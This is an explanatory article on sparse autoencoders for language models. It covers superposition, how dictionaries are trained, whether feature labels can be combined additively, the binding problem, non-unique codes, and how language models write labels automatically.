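# Whether the features of sparse dictionaries can be labelled independently

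## Sparse dictionaries, features and labels

A sparse dictionary is a learned list of directions that lets researchers rewrite the internal state of a neural network as a sum of a few parts. The list usually has thousands or millions of entries, of which perhaps a hundred apply at any one point in a text. Each entry is a feature, and many features have a label, a short description such as "Arabic text" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers usually learn a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network trained on the activity of the network they want to understand.

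Someone who wants to know what a language model was representing when it refused a request can list the features active at that point and read their labels one by one. This assumes that a label written for one feature, studied alone, still holds when a hundred other features are active. Whether it does is partly an empirical question, because the answer depends on which features fire together, exclude each other, share a label or act on the same outputs.

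### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector. A list of *n* numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space of *n* dimensions, and most of the field's vocabulary (directions, angles, dimensions) comes from that picture. Inside a layer, each number is the output of one neuron.

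Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than its activation space has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction instead of its own neuron. A plane has room for only two perpendicular arrows, but three arrows fit at 120 degrees to one another. These three interfere with one another. The cosine of 120 degrees is −½, so a reading along one arrow also picks up minus half of whatever lies along the others. If concepts are rare, this does little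 harm, because two of them are seldom present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that small networks trained on synthetic data do store more concepts than they have dimensions when the inputs are sparse, but that only a nonlinear step can filter out the resulting interference. Spaces of thousands of dimensions hold huge numbers of nearly perpendicular directions.

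Superposition makes some polysemantic neurons inevitable, since there are more features than neurons, but polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but gives equal probability to the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

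### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let *x* be the activation vector of one token, with *n* numbers in it. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns *x* into a longer list of *M* feature activations:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_M(x)d_M

*E* is a learned matrix with *M* rows and *n* columns, and *b* is a learned list of *M* offsets. The function σ makes every entry nonnegative and most entries zero. fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature *i* on this token, and dᵢ, a learned vector of *n* numbers, is that feature's direction. The vector *c* is a constant offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. *M* is usually much larger than *n*; Bricken and colleagues used up to 256 features per neuron.

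Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of tokens:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term penalizes feature activations, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) explains that the penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features with a nonzero activation on a token.

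The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU autoencoder sets negative values to zero and relies on a penalty in the loss to keep the number of positive values small. A TopK autoencoder needs no penalty because it keeps the K largest values on each token and zeroes the others. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature and zeroes any value below it, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matryoshka training, which changes the loss. It picks a series of nested sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < M and adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first m₁ features, then only the first m₂, and so on. This pushes the early features to give a usable coarse reconstruction by themselves.

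Both the loss and the TopK rule bear on labels. The loss scores only the sum of the features and has no term for whether any single feature makes sense. Researchers hope that sparse features will make sense anyway. Under TopK, whether a feature is active also depends on the values of the other features. A feature with the same value before the cut on two tokens can be active on one and inactive on the other, where K other features are stronger.

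### Feature, concept and label

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gemma Scope* that earlier papers used it both for the units of the autoencoder and for the units that the language model itself is supposed to compute with. They call the autoencoder's units "latents" to distinguish the two. *SAE Features*, a help page on Neuronpedia, the main public website for these dictionaries, conflates them again and describes each feature as a "thing that the model knows".

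A feature is a unit of the dictionary, with an index number, a direction, and an activation on every token. A concept is a property of the text or of the model's computation, such as a passage being about boats. A label is the words that a person or a language model attaches to a feature to try to name a concept. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between features and concepts, and reserves "interpretable feature" for a feature whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. But it identifies concepts by their verbal descriptions, which leaves little room for a label that misdescribes its concept.

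The best-known example of a label that only partly fits its feature comes from Templeton and colleagues. The strongest activations of feature 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations include other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is accurate for the strongest activations but incomplete for the weaker ones. The researchers suggest several possible reasons: weak activation may represent low confidence, the dictionary may have separated its features imperfectly, nearly perpendicular directions may be interfering, or the label may be slightly wrong, which is the only one of these problems that better wording would fix.

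A feature can also be useful without a label. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to make a small Qwen model refuse more requests, and they didn't need a label to choose a feature for this. They listed the features active on a sample refusal, tried them, and kept number 10,661 in layer 18. Adding its direction to the model's activations raised refusals of unsafe prompts on one test set from 60% to 76%.

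### One token through a four-feature dictionary

This example uses an invented model with a two-dimensional activation space and a dictionary of four features. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the offsets are zero, σ is ReLU, and each row of *E* equals the direction of the corresponding feature. The token is "ferry", in "We took the ferry to work", and its activation vector is (3, 1).

| Feature | Direction | Value before ReLU | Activation | Label |
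|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | boats and ships |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | commuting |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1 | 0 | cookery |
| 4 | (−0.8, −0.6) | −3 | 0 | legal disputes |

For example, the value for feature 3 before ReLU is −0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero. Two features stay active, and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), a perfect reconstruction. Real dictionaries leave an error; those of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The calculation so far has not used the words in the last column.

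Labels are used to read the result. Someone wrote each label after looking at texts on which its feature fires strongly, whatever other features were active there. The list for "ferry" is "boats and ships" at 3 and "commuting" at 1, and a reader will conclude that the model has represented a boat that people take to work. This conclusion assumes that each label means on this token what it meant on its own examples, and that the pair means nothing more than the two labels combined. The second assumption is called independent additivity.

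The decoder adds feature vectors, but this does not settle whether the features can be labelled independently, because their meanings may not add in the same way. Feature 2 turns the activation vector about 18 degrees away from the direction of feature 1. Later layers may treat that turn as "commuting". When feature 1 is strong, they may equally treat it as the difference between a ferry and a yacht, and then "commuting" would fit feature 2 only where it fires without feature 1. A labeller who looked only at the strongest examples of feature 2, where its activation is perhaps 5 or 6, might never see this second use.

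There are still good reasons to label features one at a time. A dictionary of a million features has about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to label. The method was also meant from the start to let people understand each feature separately. Bricken and colleagues argued that the space of a model's internal states grows exponentially with its dimensions, and they saw no way to understand it unless it splits into "independent components, each of which we can understand on its own".

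### Jaccard similarity and entropy

Jaccard similarity measures how much two features overlap in the tokens on which they are active. It is the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. Suppose that in a text of ten tokens, feature 1 is active on tokens 1 to 5 and feature 2 on tokens 4 to 6. Both are active on two tokens and at least one is active on six, so the similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. The score ranges from 0, when the features are never active together, to 1, when they are active on exactly the same tokens.

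The similarity score means little without a baseline. In the example, feature 1 fires on 50% of the tokens and feature 2 on 30%, so if they were independent they would coincide on 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5 tokens on average. They actually coincide on two, which is hardly more. Real features fire much less often. Two independent features that each fire on one token in a thousand have a similarity of about 0.0005, so even a score of 0.05 for such a pair is a hundred times what chance would give.

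Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Suppose someone has to guess which of the four features a label belongs to. Before reading the label, each feature has probability ¼ and the entropy is 2 bits. If the label fits features 1 and 2 equally well and the others not at all, 1 bit remains, so the label has supplied only half of what it would take to pick out its feature. If the probabilities are ½, ¼, ¼ and 0, then 1.5 bits remain.

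The formula also applies to firing patterns. A feature that is active on half of all tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. Two such features have a joint entropy of 2 bits if they are independent, but only 1 bit if one is active exactly when the other is inactive.

### From a one-layer model to public collections

Sparse autoencoders predate modern language models. Early ones, trained directly on images, found features such as edges. Their use on language models grew quickly from October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to a one-layer model with 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. About 65% of the features in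 the largest dictionary were never active on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were.

Both of those dictionaries came from models that outsiders could not run. In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models. It has over 30 million features in total, though they warned that many probably overlap. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, with up to a million features per dictionary and target L0 values from 10 to 150. Google DeepMind's release post, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), puts the stored data at about 110 petabytes. In May 2026, the Qwen team at Alibaba released *Qwen-Scope*, which has TopK dictionaries for every layer of seven models, with 50 or 100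 active features per token. Multiplying the layers by the dictionary widths gives about 37 million features.

In the autumn of 2026, Neuronpedia, the website that hosts many of these collections, let users search over 50 million features and other vectors, either by the meaning of their labels or by running a text through the model. It holds more than five terabytes of activations, labels and related data for models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B.

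Sparse dictionaries are now used for engineering as well as inspection. The Qwen team use features to steer output, find benchmarks that test the same abilities, classify toxic text and generate training data. Some researchers have become less enthusiastic. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the DeepMind team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. Peng and colleagues attribute the disappointment to tasks where the concept is known beforehand, such as detecting whether a text mentions a given subject. Simpler methods have often done better than SAEs on these tasks. In their view, the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody had specified, such as which properties of a headline predict clicks. This second kind of work depends most on labels, because the researcher learns of the concept by reading the label.

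## What it means to label features one at a time

A reader who interprets an activation by listing the labels of its active features, such as "boats and ships" and "commuting", relies on independent additivity. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) introduced the term in *Interpretability as Compression* and argued that a dictionary without this property is not interpretable.

Let z be the list of all feature activations on one token. Let zᵢ be the same list with every entry except the i-th set to zero, so that the zᵢ add up to z. An explanation function e takes such a list and returns an explanation of it. The explanation is independently additive if

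e(z) ≈ Σᵢ e(zᵢ)

The left side is the explanation of all the active features together, and the right side is the sum of the explanations each feature would get if it were the only one active.

The meaning of "adding" depends on what e returns. If e returns vectors, adding is ordinary vector addition, and if it returns words, adding usually means stringing them together. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to "The big blue bouncy ball".

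This case is easy because there is only one object and all four words apply to it, so nobody can mistake what is blue. Even so, the meaning of "big" depends on the noun it describes, since a big ball is far smaller than a big house. The definition can allow for this because it requires only approximate equality. But it includes no measure of how close two verbal explanations are, so it is hard to say when a set of labels fails to meet the definition.

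Ayonrinde and colleagues want independent additivity to hold both for labels that describe the inputs that make a feature fire and for labels that describe what the feature does to the model's output. If features are independently additive, someone who steers a model with one feature can predict the effect from that feature's label, without checking which other features are active.

### The argument for additivity

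The argument has four steps:

1. People cannot learn the meaning of every pair of features, let alone every larger set.
2. So they have to understand a set of active features through its members.
3. A linear decoder adds one fixed direction, scaled by the activation, for each active feature.
4. So the labels add too.

The first step is clearly right, and larger sets are far more numerous than pairs. One of Ayonrinde and colleagues' example dictionaries, for the early language model GPT-2, has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on a token. The number of possible sets of 65 features has 195 digits.

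The second step follows only in a weak sense. People can understand sentences they have never met without memorising pairs of words, but they use grammar as well as vocabulary, which is how they know that "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" report different events. Understanding a set through its members therefore takes a rule of combination, and addition is only the simplest one. Interactions between features may also be few. A dictionary of a million features with a few thousand interacting pairs would need a few thousand extra notes, which is manageable. Both steps concern what readers need, and neither is evidence that a real network meets that need.

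The third step is true by construction, but the fourth is the weak one. Ayonrinde and colleagues call it "immediate from the definition" that linear decoders have the property. This is correct if the explanation is the reconstructed vector itself (apart from the constant offset, which the total should include only once). They do treat vectors as explanations here, and they note that producing a natural-language statement would take an additional step. Labels are natural-language statements, so applying the result to them requires a further assumption.

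### Adding vectors and adding meanings

The missing assumption is that meanings add whenever vectors do. One reason to doubt this is that the model's later layers, which determine what a vector does, are nonlinear. Suppose one feature fires on "New" and another on "York", and a neuron in a later layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the two features' activations. The neuron outputs 0 when only one feature is active, with a value of 1, and 0.5 when both are active at 1. Someone who studied each feature separately would conclude that neither affects this neuron. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, made the same distinction between reconstruction and downstream effects. They found that departures from additivity were small in many settings but much larger when they combined steering directions.

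Language also has many wholes that differ from the sum of their parts. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, point out that "administrators" is more than a stem plus a suffix because it has its own meaning and grammar. A standard dictionary can give the whole word its own feature, alongside the features for its parts. The labels may then still add up to the meaning of the word, but only because the dictionary has an extra entry for each exception. PolySAE instead adds interaction terms to the decoder, so that two active features can also contribute jointly.

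Ayonrinde and colleagues regard nonlinear decoders as incompatible with independent additivity, because a reader could no longer interpret one feature without looking at the others. Both groups would still have to describe the exceptions, one in a longer list of features and the other in a set of interactions.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests this more directly. If a model's state is a "bag" of features, meaning a collection without order or structure, then adding a compatible adjective to a noun should add features for the adjective and leave the noun's features in place, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The paper compares the features active on the noun in prompts such as "This is a shovel." and "This is a yellow shovel.", using 200 such sequences with up to five adjectives each. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the features active on the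 bare noun switched off when adjectives came before it. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The main results are for the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, but the trends were broadly similar in models of up to 27 billion.

Bolik and colleagues ran the same test on artificial data, using dictionaries trained on activation vectors generated from 70 known directions. In sufficiently wide dictionaries, the features active on a combined input were close to the union of the features active on each part. So the method doesn't rule out the union, except under TopK, where every newly active feature has to displace another.

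It is not clear why real models behave differently. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. When features of this kind disappeared from the noun, about 80% had values close to zero before the cutoff, which suggests that they had faded rather than been actively suppressed. Bolik and colleagues think that interference between directions is too weak to explain the losses. They also doubt that the main cause is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one, because Matryoshka dictionaries, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed similar losses.

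Some of the loss may be harmless. Adding "yellow" changes the word just before "shovel", so a feature for nouns that directly follow "a" should switch off. The experiment also measures which features fire, not whether their labels are correct. The features active on "yellow shovel" could be quite different from those active on "shovel" and still have labels that together describe a yellow shovel. But the result does count against the idea that a word contributes a stable set of labels, to which other words add theirs.

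Bolik and colleagues also tested a consequence of the bag picture, in which a word's meaning is the sum of its labels. If this picture were right, words that share many features should seem similar to people, and a typical bird such as a robin should share more features with "bird" than a penguin does. They ranked the members of each category by how much their features overlapped with those of the category name, measured by Jaccard similarity, and compared the rankings with human ratings of typicality. The correlations were around zero for most categories. However, the original activations also match human typicality poorly, which weakens this evidence against additive labels because the mismatch may come from the model rather than the dictionary.

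### Statistical independence

The word "independent" in "independent additivity" invites confusion with statistical independence. Two features are statistically independent if

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)

where P(i) is the share of tokens on which feature *i* is active and P(i, j) is the share on which both are. This is a fact about when features fire. Independent additivity is about what they mean when they fire together, and a pair of features can have either property without the other.

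Take one feature that fires on every mention of an animal and another that fires on every mention of a bird. If animals appear on 5% of tokens and birds on 1%, independence would put both features on 0.05% of tokens. They actually coincide on 1%, because every bird is an animal. This is twenty times the chance rate, and yet "bird" and "animal" are both correct on every one of those tokens. The second label is redundant, but the pair still adds up to the right description. (A real dictionary may well split this pair differently, into "bird" and "other animal", because that takes fewer active features.)

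"Fake" and "gun" are an example of the opposite. In some collection of texts, the two features might occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, but a fake gun is not a gun. Unlike "blue", which narrows down the objects a noun applies to, "fake" refers to objects the noun does not apply to. A person who reads both labels will probably understand this, because English speakers know how "fake" changes the meaning of a noun. But a monitoring program that raises an alarm whenever the feature "gun" is active will wrongly raise one for a fake gun. Some pairs, such as "red" and "herring", have neither property. They occur together more often than chance predicts, and the phrase usually refers to something that is neither red nor a fish.

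Statistical independence also depends on the text. "Fake" and "gun" will probably be correlated in a collection of toy reviews but may almost never appear together in art-auction reports, even though a fake gun is the same thing in both. Measuring how often features fire together therefore can't establish that labels add, but it can show which combinations are common enough to be worth checking.

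Ayonrinde and colleagues connect the two properties at one point, arguing that under independent additivity the description length of a set of activations (the number of bits needed to transmit it) is the sum of the lengths for the individual features. Each feature can always be encoded separately, but this is the most efficient way only if the features are statistically independent. If one feature is active exactly when another is inactive, encoding them separately wastes bits, although their labels might still add.

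### Composition as addition, and the binding problem

So far the question has been whether labels add when a decoder adds vectors. A related question is whether the model itself represents several things at once by adding its representations of each. Chris Olah calls this "composition as addition" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah defines a linear representation by this property and "intensity as scaling", which means that the model represents a stronger instance of the same thing with a longer vector in the same direction.

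Olah introduced the definition to correct an earlier one, which had mixed up linear behaviour with the separate claim that each feature is a single direction. Olah thinks linear behaviour matters much more. If it fails, many questions about how to understand networks reopen, although Olah is not confident that the definition will last. Ayonrinde and colleagues see their property, independent additivity, as directly analogous to composition as addition, except that it concerns the features and decoder of the autoencoder rather than the true features that generate the data.

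Even if a model does compose by addition, a plain sum leaves something out. Imagine a picture of a red triangle beside a blue square, and a model with one direction for each colour and shape. Its state is

red + triangle + blue + square

A blue triangle beside a red square gives the same sum, because the order of addition makes no difference. The four labels are correct for both pictures, but a reader can't tell from them which shape is red. This is called the binding problem. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates it with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. In 1988, long before sparse autoencoders, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in expressing such relations. Researchers have since proposed many mechanisms by which networks could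 overcome this limit.

In a language model, part of the problem disappears because each token has its own activation vector. If "red" is active on the token "triangle" and "blue" on the token "square", the two lists of labels are unambiguous. The problem returns wherever one vector has to represent the whole scene, for instance at the end of a sentence, just before the model answers a question about the scene.

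One of the proposed mechanisms is matrix binding. To represent an ordered pair (x, y), the network multiplies each vector by its own matrix before adding:

r = Ax + By

Let "duck" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "capybara" be (0, 1, 0, 0). Adding them gives (1, 1, 0, 0) whichever animal is on top. Suppose instead that *A* leaves the top animal's vector unchanged, and *B* moves the first two numbers of the bottom animal's vector into the last two places. Adding the results gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for a duck on a capybara and (0, 1, 1, 0) for a capybara on a duck.

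A dictionary trained on such vectors will probably have four directions instead of two, because "duck on top" and "duck underneath" now point different ways. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. Additive labels can still work, but only if the labeller writes "duck underneath" instead of "duck", and the position can be hard to notice. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds to each token a transformed copy of the previous token's vector. The dictionary would then have one feature for toxic content in the current token and another for toxic content in the previous one. A labeller could easily call both "toxic text", even though they might affect the next word quite differently.

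Other mechanisms make labelling harder. In some, the network multiplies representations instead of adding them, which could produce a separate feature for every pair of concepts. A thousand concepts would then give a million features, many of them too rare for a dictionary to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas see a possible sign of this in the features found by Bricken and colleagues, which include one for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single feature for English prepositions.

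There is also some evidence that language models use identifiers to bind tokens. Each token carries an arbitrary vector, and two tokens belong together if their vectors match. The vectors have no meaning of their own, so there is nothing for a label to name, and anyone who examines the features of one token at a time will miss the match.

It is uncertain how much of this happens in real networks, and Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural. But the limit on plain sums follows from arithmetic. Adding four features called "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" gives the same vector for a red triangle and a blue square as for a blue triangle and a red square. If a vector distinguishes the two pairs, the difference must lie in something other than those four features.

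### Two codes for the same activation

Ayonrinde (2024) raises a different difficulty in *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*. Interpreting an activation vector with a dictionary requires a code, which is a list of feature activations that rebuilds the vector. Each code gives the vector its own set of labels. If two codes rebuild it equally well with the same number of active features, the usual standards for a sparse autoencoder, accuracy and sparsity, give no reason to prefer either one.

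Suppose that a dictionary contains the directions f₁ and f₂ and also

f₃ = f₂ − αf₁

for some number α greater than −1. The code (1, 1, 0) gives f₁ + f₂. The code (1 + α, 0, 1) gives

(1 + α)f₁ + f₂ − αf₁ = f₁ + f₂

which is the same vector. Both codes have two active features, but one uses the labels of features 1 and 2 and the other uses the labels of features 1 and 3.

The invented dictionary for "ferry" contains such a triple. Its third direction, "cookery", is (−0.6, 0.8), which is f₂ − 0.75f₁ rescaled to length 1. The encoder decomposed the activation vector (3, 1) into "boats and ships" at 3 and "commuting" at 1. But "boats and ships" at 3.75 and "cookery" at 1.25 give (3.75 − 0.75, 1), which is also (3, 1). This second combination would represent something like a ship's galley.

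If labels were perfectly additive, both codes would produce the same explanation. The label of feature 3 would then have to mean "commuting" minus three quarters of "boats and ships", and English has no way of subtracting one label from another. Additivity is demanding when there are more directions than dimensions, because every exact relation among the directions must also hold among their labels. The GPT-2 dictionary has 25,000 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so there are at least 24,232 independent relations.

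But most of those relations involve hundreds of features at once, so exact ties between sparse codes should be rare. If two different codes with 65 active features each gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 130 directions that sums to zero. Random directions in 768 dimensions almost never cancel like this unless there are more than 768 of them, so an exact tie needs a coincidence such as the relation between f₁, f₂ and f₃ above. Approximate ties are more plausible because dictionaries are inexact. The GPT-2 dictionary leaves about 7% of the variance unexplained, and codes whose reconstructions differ by less than this error are about equally good.

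An obvious reply is that the encoder returns only one code. Ayonrinde answers that the encoder is just a convenient way of finding a code, and that a different encoder trained for the same decoder could give different results. This is true, but labels depend on the encoder as well as the decoder. A labeller writes "cookery" for feature 3 after seeing the texts on which a particular encoder activates it. If another encoder activated feature 3 on "ferry", the label would have to change. It is therefore not surprising that labels fail when someone combines them with a code from elsewhere. Ayonrinde's argument is stronger against people who treat a label as the meaning of a direction, whichever method produced the activations.

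Ayonrinde also gives an example from a real dictionary, a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 features for layer 16 of a Gemma 2 model. Features 2,861, 12,998 and 16,146 approximately satisfy the relation as f₁, f₂ and f₃, with α = 0.01. According to the automatic labels on Neuronpedia, the first and second features are about symbols, while the first and third together cover symbols and expressions of inability.

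The example is weak because α is so small. If f₃ equals f₂ minus one hundredth of f₁, then f₂ and f₃ are less than 0.6 degrees apart. The two codes are (1, 1, 0) and (1.01, 0, 1), so the second mostly swaps feature 12,998 for a near-duplicate. Feature 2,861 hardly matters, and almost any other feature could take its place. The relation is also only approximate, and an error of more than a hundredth of a vector's length would be larger than the term in f₁.

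That leaves a pair of nearly parallel directions with very different labels. One label may be wrong, or the encoder may activate the two features on different texts. In the second case, both labels could accurately describe when their features fire, even though the features add almost the same vector to the reconstruction. Neither explanation requires the non-uniqueness argument, which implies that conflicts are largest when α is large. Ayonrinde found the example in a few minutes on a laptop and expects more striking ones to exist, especially in larger dictionaries with more active features. That is plausible, but this example doesn't show that they exist.

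### Preferring the shorter description

As a remedy, Ayonrinde proposes choosing the code with the shorter description, measured in bits. An activation value with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to transmit, so rarer values take more bits. Suppose that α = 3 and that, when feature 1 is active, its value is 1 a quarter of the time and 4 one time in 32. Then the code (1, 1, 0) needs 2 bits for the value of feature 1, and the code (4, 0, 1) needs 5. If features 2 and 3 need the same number of bits, the first code is 3 bits shorter, so it is the one to choose.

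This works only with the actual distribution of each feature's values. Ayonrinde and colleagues also use a simpler estimate, L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits, where *B* is the number of bits per activation value and *D* is the size of the dictionary. For the GPT-2 dictionary, this is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. This estimate depends on how many features are active, not which ones, so it cannot break the tie between the two codes.

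A simpler way to break the tie is to prefer the code with the smaller sum of activations. For "ferry" the sums are 4 and 5, so "commuting" is preferred to "cookery". ReLU autoencoders already have such a penalty in their loss. Ayonrinde objects that there is no principled reason to choose this sum over, for example, the sum of squares, and that it adds a third criterion to accuracy and sparsity, whereas description length replaces sparsity, leaving two. But Ayonrinde also suggests that preferring small activations could make sense if features behave linearly only near the origin.

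Description length depends on the choice of how finely to round the activations and which texts supply the probabilities. For the same model state on the same token, one code may be shorter than another when the probabilities come from news articles, but longer when they come from computer programs. The criterion also favours common features over rare ones. This is reasonable when nothing else distinguishes two codes, but it will be wrong in some of the unusual cases that people most want to find.

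In a later paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss the proposal as part of a wider treatment of simplicity. They distinguish parsimony, which counts the entities in an explanation, from conciseness, which counts bits, and from complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that can generate the explanation. Sparsity is a form of parsimony, so the proposal amounts to replacing parsimony with conciseness. They credit this change with making explanations unique, but they also write that different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently and that interpretability research has not settled on one. They also accept that explanations from sparse autoencoders may remain ad hoc, because some active features can take almost any value with little effect on the model's output.

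Ayonrinde advises that people who use existing dictionaries can probably keep treating the encoder's activations as correct. The remedy would not help much with the Gemma Scope example anyway, because it chooses between codes without checking the labels. If two features have nearly the same direction but conflicting labels, counting bits will tend to select the one that fires more often, whether or not its label is right.

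## How a feature is given its label

Language models write nearly all feature labels, because a dictionary can have millions of features, far more than people could describe by hand. The method began with neurons. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI showed GPT-4 texts that activated individual neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, and asked it what the texts had in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for sparse autoencoders. It has four steps:

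1. Record where every feature fires in a large body of text. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text.
2. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires.
3. Put double angle brackets around the tokens on which it fires, and list their activation values after the passage.
4. Ask a language model, the explainer, for a short description of the pattern.

The first step leaves some features without a label. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features never fired on those 10 million tokens. Longer passages reduced this to 5%, and text closer to the dictionaries' training data reduced it to 1%.

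The explainer doesn't have to be a leading model. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about as well as a person who labelled 100 features. It could label a million features for about $200. Asking it to reason step by step or showing it 60 examples instead of 40 hardly helped.

### Strong and weak activations

Choosing only the passages with the strongest activations can make a label too narrow. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the explainer saw those passages and described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or shields one thing from another. When Paulo and colleagues instead drew passages from the whole range of activations, the explainer described words for separation in space or time, together with "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". A judge who saw only the label could pick out the activating passages with 74% accuracy using the narrow label and 93% using the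 broader one.

The weaker activations show that this feature responds to more than the idea of separation. It may respond to spelling rather than meaning, since the clearest thing that "buffer", "film buff" and "Buffy" have in common is the letters "buff".

Wider sampling can also make a label worse. Another feature fires most strongly on descriptions of food, often leftovers, and a label based on those passages had an accuracy of 89%. When the explainer was given examples from the whole range, it produced a label about words that come before or after prepositions and articles, which had an accuracy of 54%, little better than guessing. Overall, though, sampling the whole range worked slightly better, with a median detection score of 0.74 against 0.72. Labels based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of its weak activations.

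### What else was active

The pipeline shows the explainer the passages where one feature fires, but not the several dozen other features active on the same tokens. The label can therefore describe anything those passages share, including meaning that other features carry.

The prompt used by Paulo and colleagues shows how one feature's label can include the meaning of another. In its worked example, the marked tokens are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer for the explainer to imitate is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The marked tokens support "common idioms", but the sentiment comes largely from the surrounding text, and a separate feature for positive sentiment could be active in all three passages. If so, the idiom feature's label also describes the sentiment feature, and a reader who combines the two labels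 will count the sentiment twice.

Alternatively, the feature may fire only on cheerful idioms, which would make the label correct. The three passages fit both readings. Sampling across activation strengths doesn't settle which is right, because two features that usually fire together will also do so in most of the samples. Telling the two readings apart would take an idiom in a gloomy text.

### Labels from the tokens a feature promotes

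Instead of the texts that activate a feature, an explainer can look at the tokens that the feature makes more likely. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of finding these tokens. The first, VocabProj, needs only the feature's direction *d*. In its last step, a language model normalizes its final activation vector and multiplies it by a matrix *U*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token. VocabProj puts *d* through this step as if it were the whole activation vector:

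w = U · norm(d)

The explainer then writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages, sets the feature to a high activation, and collects the tokens whose scores change most on average.

Labels from promoted tokens generally described a feature's effect on the output better, while labels from activating texts better described what triggers it. Combining the two usually gave the best results on both. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, so its full meaning is something like "trade war" or "bidding war", which neither the texts nor the promoted words would show alone.

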